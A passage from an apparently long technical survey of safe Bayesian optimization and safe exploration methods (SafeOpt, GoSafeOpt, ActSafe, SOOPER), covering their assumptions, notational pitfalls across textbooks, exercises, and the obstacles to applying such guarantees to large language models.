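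The method in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) also enlarges the recovery region as the model improves. It uses a Lyapunov function v(s), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If a controller lowers v at every step from every state with v(s) ≤ c, a system that starts in that region can never leave it and eventually settles at the target.

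The Gaussian process gives an upper limit on v at the next state, so the algorithm can check this condition without knowing the exact dynamics. It checks a grid of states, adding a margin to cover the states in between, and finds the largest c that passes. While exploring, it can then take any action in this region that is certain to keep v at most c. More data tighten the limits, which allows a larger region and a better controller.

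In a simulation, the method trained a small neural network to balance a pendulum, using a physical model that understated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the recovery region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. The team again used a factor of 2 instead of the theoretical one. The grid is another obstacle because it grows as steeply with each extra state variable as SafeOpt's does with each extra setting. A pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and speed.

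The method also needs a controller that already works near the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that engineers can often design one from the rough physical model, because most models are accurate close to the target. This is a much weaker requirement than having a backup for every state, which the thesis says often amounts to solving "the problem by assumption". The user still has to know how far from the target the first controller can be trusted.

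### How errors grow over several steps

Checking one step at a time keeps the system close to the recovery region. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that lets the system travel further by planning several steps ahead. For each step of a plan, the algorithm computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. All the ellipsoids must avoid forbidden states, and the last must lie inside the recovery region.

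The system carries out only the first action, and then the algorithm makes a new plan. If it can't find one that meets the conditions, the system follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the known controller. The system therefore always has a safe fallback, as long as the ellipsoids contain the true states.

However, each ellipsoid has to cover the errors from all the earlier steps as well as a new one. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the model adds an error of up to 0.02 at each step and the system multiplies any existing error by 1.5. The error can then reach 0.02 after one step, 0.05 after two, 0.095 after three, 0.16 after four and 0.26 after five. If there is room for an error of 0.2 at the end of the plan, the plan can have at most four steps.

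Feedback stops deviations from growing by correcting them along the way. If it reduced the stretching factor from 1.5 to 0.8, the error in this example would never exceed 0.1. Koller and colleagues include such corrections in their plans but fix the strength of the corrections in advance, because optimising it proved difficult.

One experiment measured how the planning horizon affects exploration on a simulated pendulum, starting with 25 measurements and adding 300 more. To isolate the choice of where to measure, the algorithm was allowed to reset the pendulum to any state from which it could plan a safe return. With a horizon of one step, it could explore only just outside the recovery region and soon stopped learning much. Four steps gave the best exploration. With five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the algorithm became too cautious.

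A short horizon may be enough to plan an emergency stop but not to choose a good action. A racing driver can plan how to brake within a few metres, but must look past the next bend to choose the right speed. Koller and colleagues therefore make two plans at once, a cautious short one for safety and an approximate longer one for performance, and require both to begin with the same action.

Choosing the best action first and correcting it for safety afterwards can keep a system from reaching the best safe position. For example, suppose a system at position 0 can move one step left, move one step right or stay put. Position −1 has a reward of 2 but is forbidden, position 1 has a reward of 1, and all other positions have none. A planner that ignores safety chooses to move left. The closest safe action is to stay put, so a filter that makes the smallest possible correction leaves the system at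 0 forever. Planning for safety and performance together leads it to position 1.

The recovery controller was also easier to obtain in the pendulum experiment than it would be in practice. The team used the pendulum's true equations near the upright position to design the controller and work out a cautious recovery region. Only the learning algorithm used a model with the wrong mass and no friction. On a real machine, engineers would have to establish a valid recovery region without the true equations, before the algorithm had collected any data.

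### Stopping a trial before it fails

A recovery controller can also help with the original problem of tuning a few settings. SafeOpt uses only the result at the end of each trial, so it can't try a setting that it hasn't certified as safe beforehand. But a computer can measure a robot's state many times a second and interrupt a trial with the recovery controller if it is going wrong. It can therefore test settings outside the certified set and find safe regions beyond a gap that SafeOpt could never cross.

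*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm built on this idea. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. Next, it starts trials from other states to learn which controller settings can recover from which states. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range and switches to a backup if the robot's state reaches the edge of the known recoverable region. A setting that completes its trial without interruption joins the safe set, and SafeOpt can continue from there.

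In one experiment, GoSafe tuned two numbers in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum. After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials to learn about recovery, it began its wider search. It interrupted most of the trials in this search but eventually found a second safe region, where the best setting was slightly better than any in the first, so it gained only a little performance over SafeOpt. The pole never dropped. The usual constrained method, which tolerates failures, needed far fewer trials to find a similar setting (28 and 18 in two runs), but it failed 10 and 7 times.

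GoSafe also has to explore a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this step. If a setting keeps the robot safe from the usual start, it must also be safe to switch to that setting in any state the robot passes through on the way. The algorithm therefore stores each state visited in a safe trial with that trial's setting as a backup, and needs no extra trials to find one.

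During a risky trial, the algorithm compares the current state s with the stored pairs. The trial may continue as long as at least one pair, with setting x_b and state s_b, satisfies

$$\ell(x_b) \ge L_s\left(\|s - s_b\| + \Xi\right)$$

for every safety limit. Here ℓ(x_b) is the lower bound on the backup's safety value, L_s limits how fast that value can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two checks. If no pair qualifies, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

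For example, if ℓ(x_b) = 0.5, L_s = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot may move up to 0.20 away from the stored state. By the next check it can be at most 0.25 away, where the backup still guarantees a safety value of 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, so the robot can still switch to it safely. This guarantee depends only on the algorithm's information about the backups, so it holds even when the model has no information about the new setting.

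This rule adds several assumptions to SafeOpt's:

- The measured state must contain everything that affects what happens next, including velocities.
- The user must know L_s and Ξ as well as the norm bound and the slope limit for the settings.
- Each safety value must be the lowest value of some quantity during the trial, such as the distance to a wall. A limit on a running total, such as energy use, would not work, because the trial may have used up most of the allowance before the backup takes over.

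Lowest values of this kind can have kinks, which makes the norm bound harder to satisfy.

The search can still miss the best setting. If that setting takes the robot through states far from all the stored ones, the algorithm will interrupt the trial even though it would have ended safely. It retries such settings after collecting more backups, but some may remain out of reach. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Dünnbier and colleagues, 2025) instead uses knowledge transfer to explore separate safe regions, and reports that this method needs less data than earlier ones.

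Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated task with two settings and six state variables, it found a separate safe region that SafeOpt missed, and its best result was within 0.007 of the best from an exhaustive grid search. On average, 99.9% of its evaluations were safe, which implies about four unsafe trials among the experiment's 4,000. These failures occurred during the ordinary SafeOpt steps, not during the interrupted trials.

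On the real arm, the algorithm tuned three stiffness settings while the arm followed a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, it never broke the limit. It found a controller that was stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately. It also did better than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger numbers of settings. The team could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so part of the gain may have come from reaching distant settings in the same region sooner.

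The team used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the kernel settings, the scaling factor and the distances in the switching rule. They then fixed the scaling factor and adjusted the rest in careful experiments on the arm itself. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to verify in practice.

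## Which theses and tutorials teach this, and what does each leave out?

A student needs several texts, because none combines full proofs with a detailed discussion of guessed scaling factors. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote the original SafeOpt paper, supervised Berkenkamp's thesis and co-wrote lecture notes on the foundations. The most detailed criticism of guessed factors comes from RWTH Aachen University, where four of the 2026 tutorial's six authors work. A newcomer who reads only the Zurich texts could easily mistake the factor of 2 for a minor practical detail.

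### Where to learn the background

The easiest introduction is *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence* (Krause and Hübotter, 2025), the notes for a one-semester graduate course. Readers need a first course in machine learning and some probability, calculus and linear algebra. Every chapter ends with exercises, and there are more than 60 pages of solutions at the back. Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) accompany the course.

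The notes introduce Gaussian processes through linear regression, then cover kernels, the choice of hyperparameters, and Bayesian optimization. They cover safety at the end, as part of reinforcement learning with a learned model. No section title includes safe Bayesian optimization, so the notes are best for learning the methods SafeOpt builds on.

They also teach the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data cannot remove. Berkenkamp relies on this distinction. Uncertainty about how the quadrotor will fly with an untried setting is epistemic, while the small differences between repeated flights with the same setting are aleatoric. SafeOpt's posterior standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, and the noise variance describes aleatoric uncertainty.

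Control engineers may prefer to start with the tutorial by Stenger and colleagues, which teaches Bayesian optimization through one example with code. In the example, a cart has to follow a target position while balancing a pole. Only one of the controller's four numbers is tuned, between −10 and −2, in 30-second trials. Stenger and colleagues omit the equations of motion because the optimiser never uses them. The tutorial part covers only ordinary Bayesian optimization, and the safe version comes later, in the review of advanced methods.

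A safety limit added to this example would need a measure separate from the cost. As printed, the cost formula adds the four weighted state errors before taking the absolute value, so a position error of 0.1 and a velocity error of −0.1 cancel. The largest angle of the pole during a trial would be a better safety measure.

The second chapter of Berkenkamp's thesis covers more topics in under 40 pages, including optimal control, stability, Gaussian processes, the RKHS and earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. It moves quickly and has no exercises. It suits a reader who knows some machine learning and wants to see how SafeOpt relates to control theory.

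The thesis is also directly linked to AI safety. Berkenkamp takes the distinction between an unknown environment and a wrongly specified objective from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Berkenkamp also held a fellowship from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research.

### Where to find the proofs

Sui's Caltech thesis, *Online Learning for the Control of Human Standing via Spinal Cord Stimulation* (2017), covers SafeOpt in one chapter. The chapter has the theorem and the same three kinds of experiment as the original paper, with the proofs in an appendix. Most of the other theory chapters are about learning from comparisons instead of scores.

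The title could mislead a reader looking for a human trial of SafeOpt. In the thesis's experiments with paralysed patients, a variant of another algorithm, Correlational Dueling, chose the electrodes and was at least as effective as a human experimenter. The SafeOpt chapter uses recorded data for its stimulation test.

Berkenkamp's third chapter is the better place to learn the version with several safety limits. The main text gives only the idea of each proof, and a ten-page appendix gives the details. Berkenkamp calls a model "well-calibrated" if its confidence intervals are valid in the sense the proofs need. A student can therefore study the safety argument first and then learn which models qualify.

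In the fifth chapter, on learning a system's dynamics, Berkenkamp proves a regret bound for an algorithm that explores only where this might improve performance, but the proof ignores safety constraints. He discusses how to combine the algorithm with the safe methods but leaves the problem open. This is difficult because a system may have to learn about poor trajectories before the best one can be shown to be safe, and an algorithm that explores only to improve performance may not try them. A car, for example, may need to practise recovering from a slide before it can safely take a bend at full speed.

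Turchetta's 2021 doctoral thesis, from the same group, continues from there. It extends goal-directed safe exploration to machines whose operating conditions change, and tests this on a rotating drive. It also presents a way to use prior knowledge without the usual smoothness assumption, and this method works with deep reinforcement learning. The first part of the thesis covers a different problem, how controllers can cope with conditions absent from their training data.

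*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) surveys the alternatives to SafeOpt, comparing eighteen algorithms from four fields. Two tables sort them by how they determine safety, whether they need a safe seed and how many limits they can handle. The survey has no proofs, code or exercises, but it helps a newcomer see which of SafeOpt's features are optional. For example, a 2009 method called violation avoidance needs no seed. It assumes that an untried input is safe if the nearest tried input was safe. Other methods in the survey learn only from whether a simulation crashed.

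Kim and colleagues also separate safety limits from feasibility limits, which many texts treat alike. A drug that is too expensive to sell breaks a feasibility limit, but testing it harms nobody. A drug that poisons patients breaks a safety limit even if it is cheap enough to sell.

### What the texts say about guessed factors

In a short section on practical changes, Berkenkamp openly acknowledges the guess, explaining that the proved factor may be too conservative for experiments and that a constant may be used instead. According to Berkenkamp, using a constant roughly corresponds, under the Bayesian reading, to limiting the failure probability in each round rather than over the whole run.

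The difference can be large. With a factor of 2, an input that only just passes the safety test has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe if the model is right. If 30 trials each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50%. The real risk is usually lower because most certified inputs pass by a wider margin.

The same section has a lemma stating that every trial remains safe without a Lipschitz constant. The lemma assumes the proved factor, so it doesn't cover the quadrotor flights described a few pages later, which used a factor of 2.

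Kim and colleagues describe β only as a parameter that sets the width of the confidence interval. They give no formula for it and don't connect it to the norm bound B, so a reader could think that any value works. They do list estimating an unknown Lipschitz constant as an open question.

Short summaries tend not to spell out the assumptions. Krause's seminar talk *Safe and efficient exploration in reinforcement learning* covers both tuning settings and learning dynamics. In the abstract, Krause promises methods that are safe and find the reachable optimum "under some regularity conditions", which include the norm bound B.

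The eight-page 2025 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, written for control researchers, is the quickest corrective. It covers both the guessed factors and the missing norm bound, but omits the equations of the Gaussian process, the formula for the valid factor and all the proofs. The full analysis is in the longer journal paper by Fiedler and colleagues. Stenger and colleagues also state the problem clearly.

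### The Python library

The SafeOpt library, which accompanies the quadrotor papers, is the easiest way to watch the algorithm run. In the documentation, the developers recommend starting with the interactive notebooks. The command `pip install safeopt` installs the package, which also needs GPy, a library for Gaussian processes. Because the developers no longer actively maintain the library, a student may have to install older versions of other packages to get it working.

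The package includes the original 2015 algorithm, the adapted version from the quadrotor papers and a version for larger numbers of settings. The last replaces the grid with particle swarms, groups of candidate points that move through the range of settings looking for good values. As Kim and colleagues describe it, separate swarms look for potential maximizers and expanders. They start from inputs already in the safe set, and the algorithm adds a new input to the set only if it is far enough from the existing ones. This keeps the set small, but the swarms can miss candidates that a full grid would include.

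A run with the defaults (a factor of 2, no Lipschitz constant and a safe set that can shrink) demonstrates cautious search, but the guarantee of the 2015 theorem does not apply to it.

### How the texts differ on the same point

The notation changes from text to text, and sometimes within one:

| Text | Goal and safety limit | Distance from the mean to each end of the interval | Lipschitz constant |
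|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, 2015 | Maximise f, keep f ≥ h | √β σ | Required |
| Berkenkamp | Maximise J, keep every c_i ≥ 0 | βσ in the lemma, √β σ in the algorithm | Required for the main theorem, not used in the flights |
| Kim and colleagues | Maximise f, keep every s_j ≥ h_j | βσ | Depends on the algorithm |
| Fiedler and colleagues, 2025 | Optimise f∗, keep f∗ ≥ h | βσ | Required |

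Berkenkamp's third chapter uses β in two ways, which can lead students into an error. The lemma on confidence intervals gives a formula for β and multiplies the standard deviation by β. The algorithm takes β from that lemma but multiplies the standard deviation by √β. In the earlier example with a norm bound of 1, the lemma gives a factor of 13.0. A student who copies the algorithm's formula would use √13.0, or about 3.6, and the intervals would be much too narrow for the guarantee to hold.

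The convergence theorems have a similar mismatch. The number of trials depends on β² in the theorem for a single task, but on β in the theorem for changing contexts. The safest approach is to treat β as the factor that multiplies the standard deviation throughout the chapter, and to square it in both theorems. The value of 2 used in the flights is also this factor. An interval of √2 standard deviations on either side of the mean would cover only 84% of a normal distribution, compared with 95% for 2.

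Berkenkamp's pseudocode contains another small error. The text defines expanders as inputs whose count of possible new safe inputs is greater than zero, but the pseudocode uses "greater than or equal to zero". A count is never negative, so every certified input would qualify. The program would then always try the most uncertain input in the safe set, which is the wasteful rule that Berkenkamp rejects in the same chapter. Its trials would be just as safe, so testing only for safety violations would not reveal the mistake.

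The texts define an expander differently when there are several safety limits. Berkenkamp requires it to help with at least one limit, but Kim and colleagues write that it must help with all of them.

Suppose the uncertified input C is one unit away from both A and B, with L = 1 and both safety limits at 0. The upper bounds for the two safety values are 1.5 and 0.8 at A, and 0.8 and 1.5 at B. A measurement at A could show that C meets the first limit, and one at B could show that it meets the second. Berkenkamp's rule makes both inputs expanders, and good results at both would certify C. Under the stricter rule, neither is an expander, so the search might never reach C.

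Several axes in the figures of Berkenkamp's thesis still have the labels f(a) and g(a) from earlier notation, although the text calls the same functions J(θ) and c_i(θ).

### A reading order with exercises

One small test function is enough for most of the exercises:

$$f(x) = 2e^{-50(x-0.4)^2} - e^{-50(x-0.8)^2}$$

In this example, the inputs are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the safety threshold is 0, and the only seed is 0.5. The function f is 1.20 at the seed and reaches its maximum of 2.00 at 0.4, and every input from 0.62 upwards is unsafe. The model uses a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and lengthscale 0.1, and measurements of f have no noise. If two candidates tie, the larger input is chosen. Adding a tiny noise variance, such as 0.000001, to the model keeps the matrix calculations stable.

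The advantage of this function is that its norm is known. It is a sum of two of the kernel's bumps with weights 2 and −1, so

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{4 + 1 - 4e^{-8}} \approx 2.24.$$

Without measurement noise, the norm itself is a valid scaling factor, so 2.24 comes from the theory and is not a guess.

To see why ordinary optimisation is unsafe, a reader can first read the chapters on Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimization by Krause and Hübotter, then program the formulas for the posterior mean and variance and run GP-UCB on the test function with a factor of 2.24. After the first trial at 0.5, GP-UCB picks 0.62, where the value is −0.02, so the second trial already breaks the limit.

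**2. Reproducing a safe run.** The reading for this step is the 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues, then Berkenkamp's third chapter. As in SafeOpt, an input is certified only if its lower bound is at least 0, and the next trial is the most uncertain candidate. The second and third trials should be at 0.55 and 0.42, with values of 0.61 and 1.96. By then the search is close to the maximum, and no later trial can be unsafe because the factor is valid.

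The third step is to read the short paper by Fiedler and colleagues and make the algorithm fail. Changing the lengthscale from 0.1 to 0.4, with everything else unchanged, causes the model to classify every input from 0.30 to 0.70 as safe after the first trial. The algorithm then tries 0.70, where the model predicts 1.06 and the true value is −0.58.

Keeping the second trial safe requires a larger factor, about 3.92, which one can find only by knowing the function. Even that factor does not guarantee that later trials will be safe. With this lengthscale, the function on the continuous range no longer belongs to the kernel's RKHS, so it has no norm bound from which to calculate a valid factor.

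The fourth step is to read the longer paper by Fiedler and colleagues, then repair the example by keeping the wrong lengthscale but certifying inputs with a slope limit instead of the model. The test function's steepest slope is just under 12.5. With L = 12.5, the first trial certifies every input within 1.20/12.5, or about 0.096, of its own. The algorithm next tries 0.59, a safe input with a value of 0.22.

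If L is then set to 5, the second trial moves to 0.74, where the value is −0.83. The slope limit protects the search from a bad model only if the limit is correct.

Readers can work through the proof in the appendix of either Sui's or Berkenkamp's thesis. As an exercise, they can rewrite Berkenkamp's interval formula, pseudocode and two convergence conditions so that β has one meaning throughout, then mark each line of the proof that would fail if β were set to 2.

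**6. Trying a machine.** After reading the tutorial by Stenger and colleagues, a student can add a limit on the pole's largest angle to their simulated cart. The student writes down the lengthscale, the factor and the evidence for each before the first trial, then runs the search 100 times with different random disturbances and counts the runs that break the limit. Violations do no harm in a simulation, so the student can repeat the count with a lengthscale twice as long to see how much the result depends on it.

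## Why is the approach seldom used on large learned models?

No published experiment up to November 2026 seems to have used SafeOpt, or any other Gaussian process safety bound, to decide which versions of a large language model were safe to try. One reason is that the explicit safe set restricts such methods to simple policies (rules for choosing actions) with few parameters, according to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also describes safe Bayesian optimization as limited to a few parameters.

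The two halves of the method have been applied to language models separately. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and Dooley, 2026) uses Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process, but no safety limit, to improve system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With 30 evaluations per task, this method had the best overall results of the prompt optimisers compared on ten tasks.

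Researchers have applied safe exploration to language models without using Gaussian processes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts eight parameters attached to a language model and keeps every version tried within a limit on average harm. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal methods to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, and tests this on tasks including question answering.

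### When a bad output does no damage

A team can usually test a new version of a language model in a sandbox, a closed environment where its outputs reach nobody. If the version writes instructions for making a poison, the team records the failure and deletes the text. Only the version the team releases has to satisfy the safety limit, so the team needs constrained optimisation rather than safe optimisation. Avoiding unsafe trials would even slow the team down, because it learns from them where the limit lies.

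A sandbox is not enough when a trial has effects outside it. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may delete files, move money or write to strangers. Its developers can first run it on a copy of the system, but the copy leaves out many of the people and programs that would respond to the agent's actions. A model that keeps learning from its users has no separate test phase. Chen and colleagues add that people may inspect or deploy versions of a model from partway through training. In some training methods, human judges also see responses from deliberately altered versions.

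Exploration is sometimes avoidable even on a live system. Suppose a filter gives each response a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. The developers can store the blocked responses, ask people to grade them and calculate how much harm a higher threshold would have let through. This doesn't work for an agent's permission to act without approval, because if a person blocks an action, nobody learns what would have happened next.

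### Dimension and computation

SafeOpt's grid soon becomes too large to handle as inputs are added. With 20 values for each of ten inputs, it has about 10¹³ entries. This is an engineering problem, and several teams have found ways to search without a full grid.

The particle swarms in the SafeOpt library are one way to search when there are many parameters to tune, and LineBO is another. LineBO, which Johannes Kirschner and colleagues published in 2019, picks a line through the space of settings, runs a safe search along it and then picks another line. Kirschner's team used it to tune SwissFEL, a Swiss particle accelerator that produces X-ray laser light. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues note that LineBO often needs hundreds of trials or even more than a thousand. That is too many for the electric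 motor they wanted to tune, because each trial takes minutes and wears the hardware.

They changed the kernel instead. The usual kernel multiplies the correlations for the separate settings, so a large change in one of six settings brings the overall correlation close to zero, even if the other five stay the same. An additive kernel sums them:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i k_i(x_i, x_i')$$

In this example, the correlation stays at 5/6, or 0.83, so each trial provides more information about distant settings. However, a purely additive model can't represent two settings that are harmless when raised separately but dangerous when raised together. Wang and colleagues add terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of settings. If every group has the same weight, the correlation in the example is 0.49. They report that their method found the best settings on the real motor more efficiently than existing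 safe methods.

Fiedler and colleagues call their version of the upper-bound rule LoS-GP-UCB. With a slope limit, the safe set consists of balls around the inputs already tried, so the program can start from a few points in each ball and climb towards the highest upper bound. They compared it with random search, a weak baseline, on functions of up to ten variables, and calculated the slope limit from the functions themselves.

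| Remedy | How it searches | Number of settings in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarms | Groups of moving candidate points | Up to 10, on test functions |
| LineBO | One line at a time | Typically 10 to 100 |
| Additive kernels | Along the edge of the safe set, then throughout it | 6 on a motor, up to 10 on test functions |
| LoS-GP-UCB | Local climbs inside safe balls | Up to 10, on test functions |

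Part of the problem is fundamental, because a better search doesn't reduce the amount of evidence that safety requires. Suppose each trial certifies every input within a distance of 0.25. In a square with sides of 1, one trial can cover about 20% of the area. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 1, it can cover about 0.0002% of the volume. A search can still succeed if a narrow safe path leads to a good setting, but it will leave the safety of most of the space unknown.

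The language model that Chen and colleagues used has about three billion weights, 30 million times the number of parameters in the largest problems in the table. But developers don't have to search them all. They often leave the weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added numbers. The eight parameters in that experiment are within the range of the methods above, so dimension alone doesn't explain why Gaussian processes are missing.

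Computing time does not explain why the approach is seldom used on large learned models either. An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column per measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many take a thousand times as long. This matters if every step of a robot's movement is a measurement. The image-based version of ActSafe starts with 200,000 steps, which would need a matrix of 40 billion entries, or about 320 gigabytes at standard precision. But if each trial evaluates a whole version of a language model, a few hundred trials need only a small matrix.

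Choosing the next prompt can be the harder calculation. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that a large collection of texts has no gradient, so finding the candidate with the highest score takes a lot of computation. They train a language model to propose candidates according to how likely each is to be the best. A safe search could use these proposals, as GoOSE can use those of any optimiser, but it would still have to certify that each one is safe.

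### Which changes are small?

Certifying an untried input as safe requires a measure of distance under which nearby inputs do similar amounts of harm. For a quadrotor, controller gains of 0.40 and 0.41 will give similar flights. Adding the word "not" to a system prompt, however, barely changes the text but may reverse its meaning.

Prompt optimisers have tried several measures of similarity. *InstructZero*, as *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) describes it, searches over soft prompts, lists of numbers from which a model writes an instruction. Its kernel is

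$$k(p_i,p_j) = \lambda\, l(p_i,p_j) + (1-\lambda)\, s(v_i,v_j),$$

where l compares the soft prompts p, s compares the resulting instructions v, and λ sets the balance between them. A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *Semantics-Behavior Coupled Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Black-Box Prompt Search*, combines the meaning of each prompt with its record of right and wrong answers on a small set of questions.

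That record may be a better guide to behaviour than the wording, but the program has to run a prompt to obtain it, and a safe method needs a measure of how similar a prompt is to earlier ones before trying it. The method of Lin and colleagues also uses a language model to invent the features that describe each prompt, and revises them as results arrive. Each revision changes the kernel and therefore the meaning of the norm bound B, so a certificate from an earlier round may no longer be valid.

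Kernels on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts or images, can fail completely. If a harmless prompt and a harmful one have the same embedding, the kernel distance d_k between them is zero. A function in the RKHS with norm at most B can change by at most B times that distance, so it must assign both prompts the same amount of harm. The true function assigns them different amounts, so it does not satisfy the norm bound for any value of B.

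For versions of a language model, there is a distance that works in principle. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose that two versions, given the same text so far and the same random numbers, choose the same next token with probability at least 99.9%. The probability that they write different responses of 500 tokens is then at most

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39.$$

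The share of harmful responses can therefore differ by at most 39 percentage points. This bound is correct but useless if the limit is 1%. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the versions would have to agree on each token with a probability of about 99.998%. The theory behind ActSafe similarly bounds the difference in cost between two policies by how much their actions differ over a whole episode.

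This obstacle is theoretical. The distance measure that has a safety proof allows only tiny steps, and the more practical measures of similarity have no proof about harm.

### Measuring harm and finding a safe start

The quadrotor's computer could calculate its tracking error after a five-second flight, but harm from a language model may be rare, appear months later or depend on who judges it. If one response in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 responses will contain no dangerous ones about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 responses with no dangerous ones. It would have to repeat the test for every version.

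*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by how many responses a model generates for a prompt before one is unsafe. A well-aligned model may produce no unsafe response within any feasible number of samples, so the paper uses survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to estimate a lower bound on how many responses it would take. This makes better use of limited data, but a safe search would still need to predict the bound for versions of the model that nobody has run.

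A trial of a language model usually covers many prompts, and its safety value is an average or a rate, so a version can satisfy the safety limit and still produce harmful responses. Such a measure is reasonable if the harm is an occasional rude answer, but not if a single response could cause a disaster.

A safe starting point is easier to find for some tasks than for others. Chen and colleagues assume that the user has one, such as a fine-tuned reference model that satisfies every limit with some margin. A model that refuses every request would also pass most tests of harmful output, but it behaves so differently from any useful model that a method using a cautious distance could certify almost nothing new from it. If developers give a model a new ability, such as control of a bank account, the record of earlier versions can't show that any use of that ability is safe.

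### Why a neural network's own uncertainty is not enough

Since Gaussian processes work poorly on images and text, a neural network could supply the prediction and the margin of error instead. A common method is to train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is used as the prediction, and the margin of error comes from how much their outputs differ.

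SafeOpt's safety proof works with any valid confidence intervals, so the model need not be a Gaussian process. For a Gaussian process, a theorem gives the factor for scaling the intervals once the user knows B and the noise level. No comparable theorem gives a usable factor for an ensemble of ordinary neural networks. Berkenkamp remarks in the thesis that one may simply trust such a model by assumption. The proof is then valid, but the user still hasn't shown that the intervals are.

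Suppose five networks predict the cost of an untried action as 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10. Their standard deviation is about 0.006, so adding two standard deviations to the mean gives an upper limit of about 0.113. If their training data contained no accidents, all five may have missed the same danger, and the true cost could be 1.

Recalibration can correct some of these errors by comparing the networks' intervals with measurements not used in training and widening the intervals if too many measurements fall outside them. But those measurements come from actions already tried, and expanding the safe set means trying new ones. Recalibration also targets the average share of misses, while the safety proof requires that there be no miss at any input the algorithm might certify.

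A Gaussian process with a guessed factor has no guarantee either, but it has two advantages. With the usual kernels, its uncertainty returns to the prior value far from the data, whereas the networks in an ensemble may agree there by accident. Its assumptions are also about the function rather than the model's errors, so an engineer can ask whether the function could be as smooth as the kernel and B imply.

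Language models that choose the trials themselves are even harder to check. In *LLINBO*, Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on them alone, because they have no explicit model of the function and no calibrated uncertainty.

### ActSafe and learned world models

ActSafe extends safe exploration to world models, which are neural networks that predict what will happen after each action, but its theory still uses a Gaussian process for the unknown dynamics. The theory assumes that the dynamics and the cost have limited slopes, the dynamics have a norm of at most B, the noise is normally distributed, and the user can supply at least one safe policy.

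ActSafe considers every dynamics model that lies within the confidence intervals. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these models. Like StageOpt, the algorithm has two stages. It first runs safe policies that visit the most uncertain situations, which improves the model and enlarges the safe set. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

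ActSafe's theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every episode uses a safe policy and that the final policy is close to the best one in the reachable set. The required number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length may require 64 times as many episodes. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the Gaussian process version explored for ten episodes without any safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty was unsafe, but ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward.

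To handle camera images, the team gave up three parts of this scheme:

- An ensemble of neural world models replaces the Gaussian process, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- An approximation replaces the search for the worst plausible model.
- A warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the robot may break the limit, replaces the safe starting policy.

The team tested this version in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs per task. It broke the cost limit much less than the other methods, although one of them earned slightly more reward. In three harder tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, it broke the limit once. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, and the team compares it to a supervised phase in a controlled setting. But on a real robot, 200,000 unprotected steps could include many crashes.

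The algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, called SOOPER, avoids the warm-up. It begins with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the action and the fallback would cost from there. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the estimate is 5, the algorithm takes the action. If it is 7, the total would be 11, so the algorithm switches to the fallback. (The actual formula gives less weight to later costs.)

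SOOPER stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks in which the training simulator differed from the test conditions. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images, using a dynamics model trained on the embeddings of a pretrained image network. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy and kept the measured cost within the limit in five repetitions. The proof assumes a known norm bound B, but the software uses neural ensembles, so the car results are evidence of good cautious behaviour but do not test the guarantee.

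### Limits on average cost

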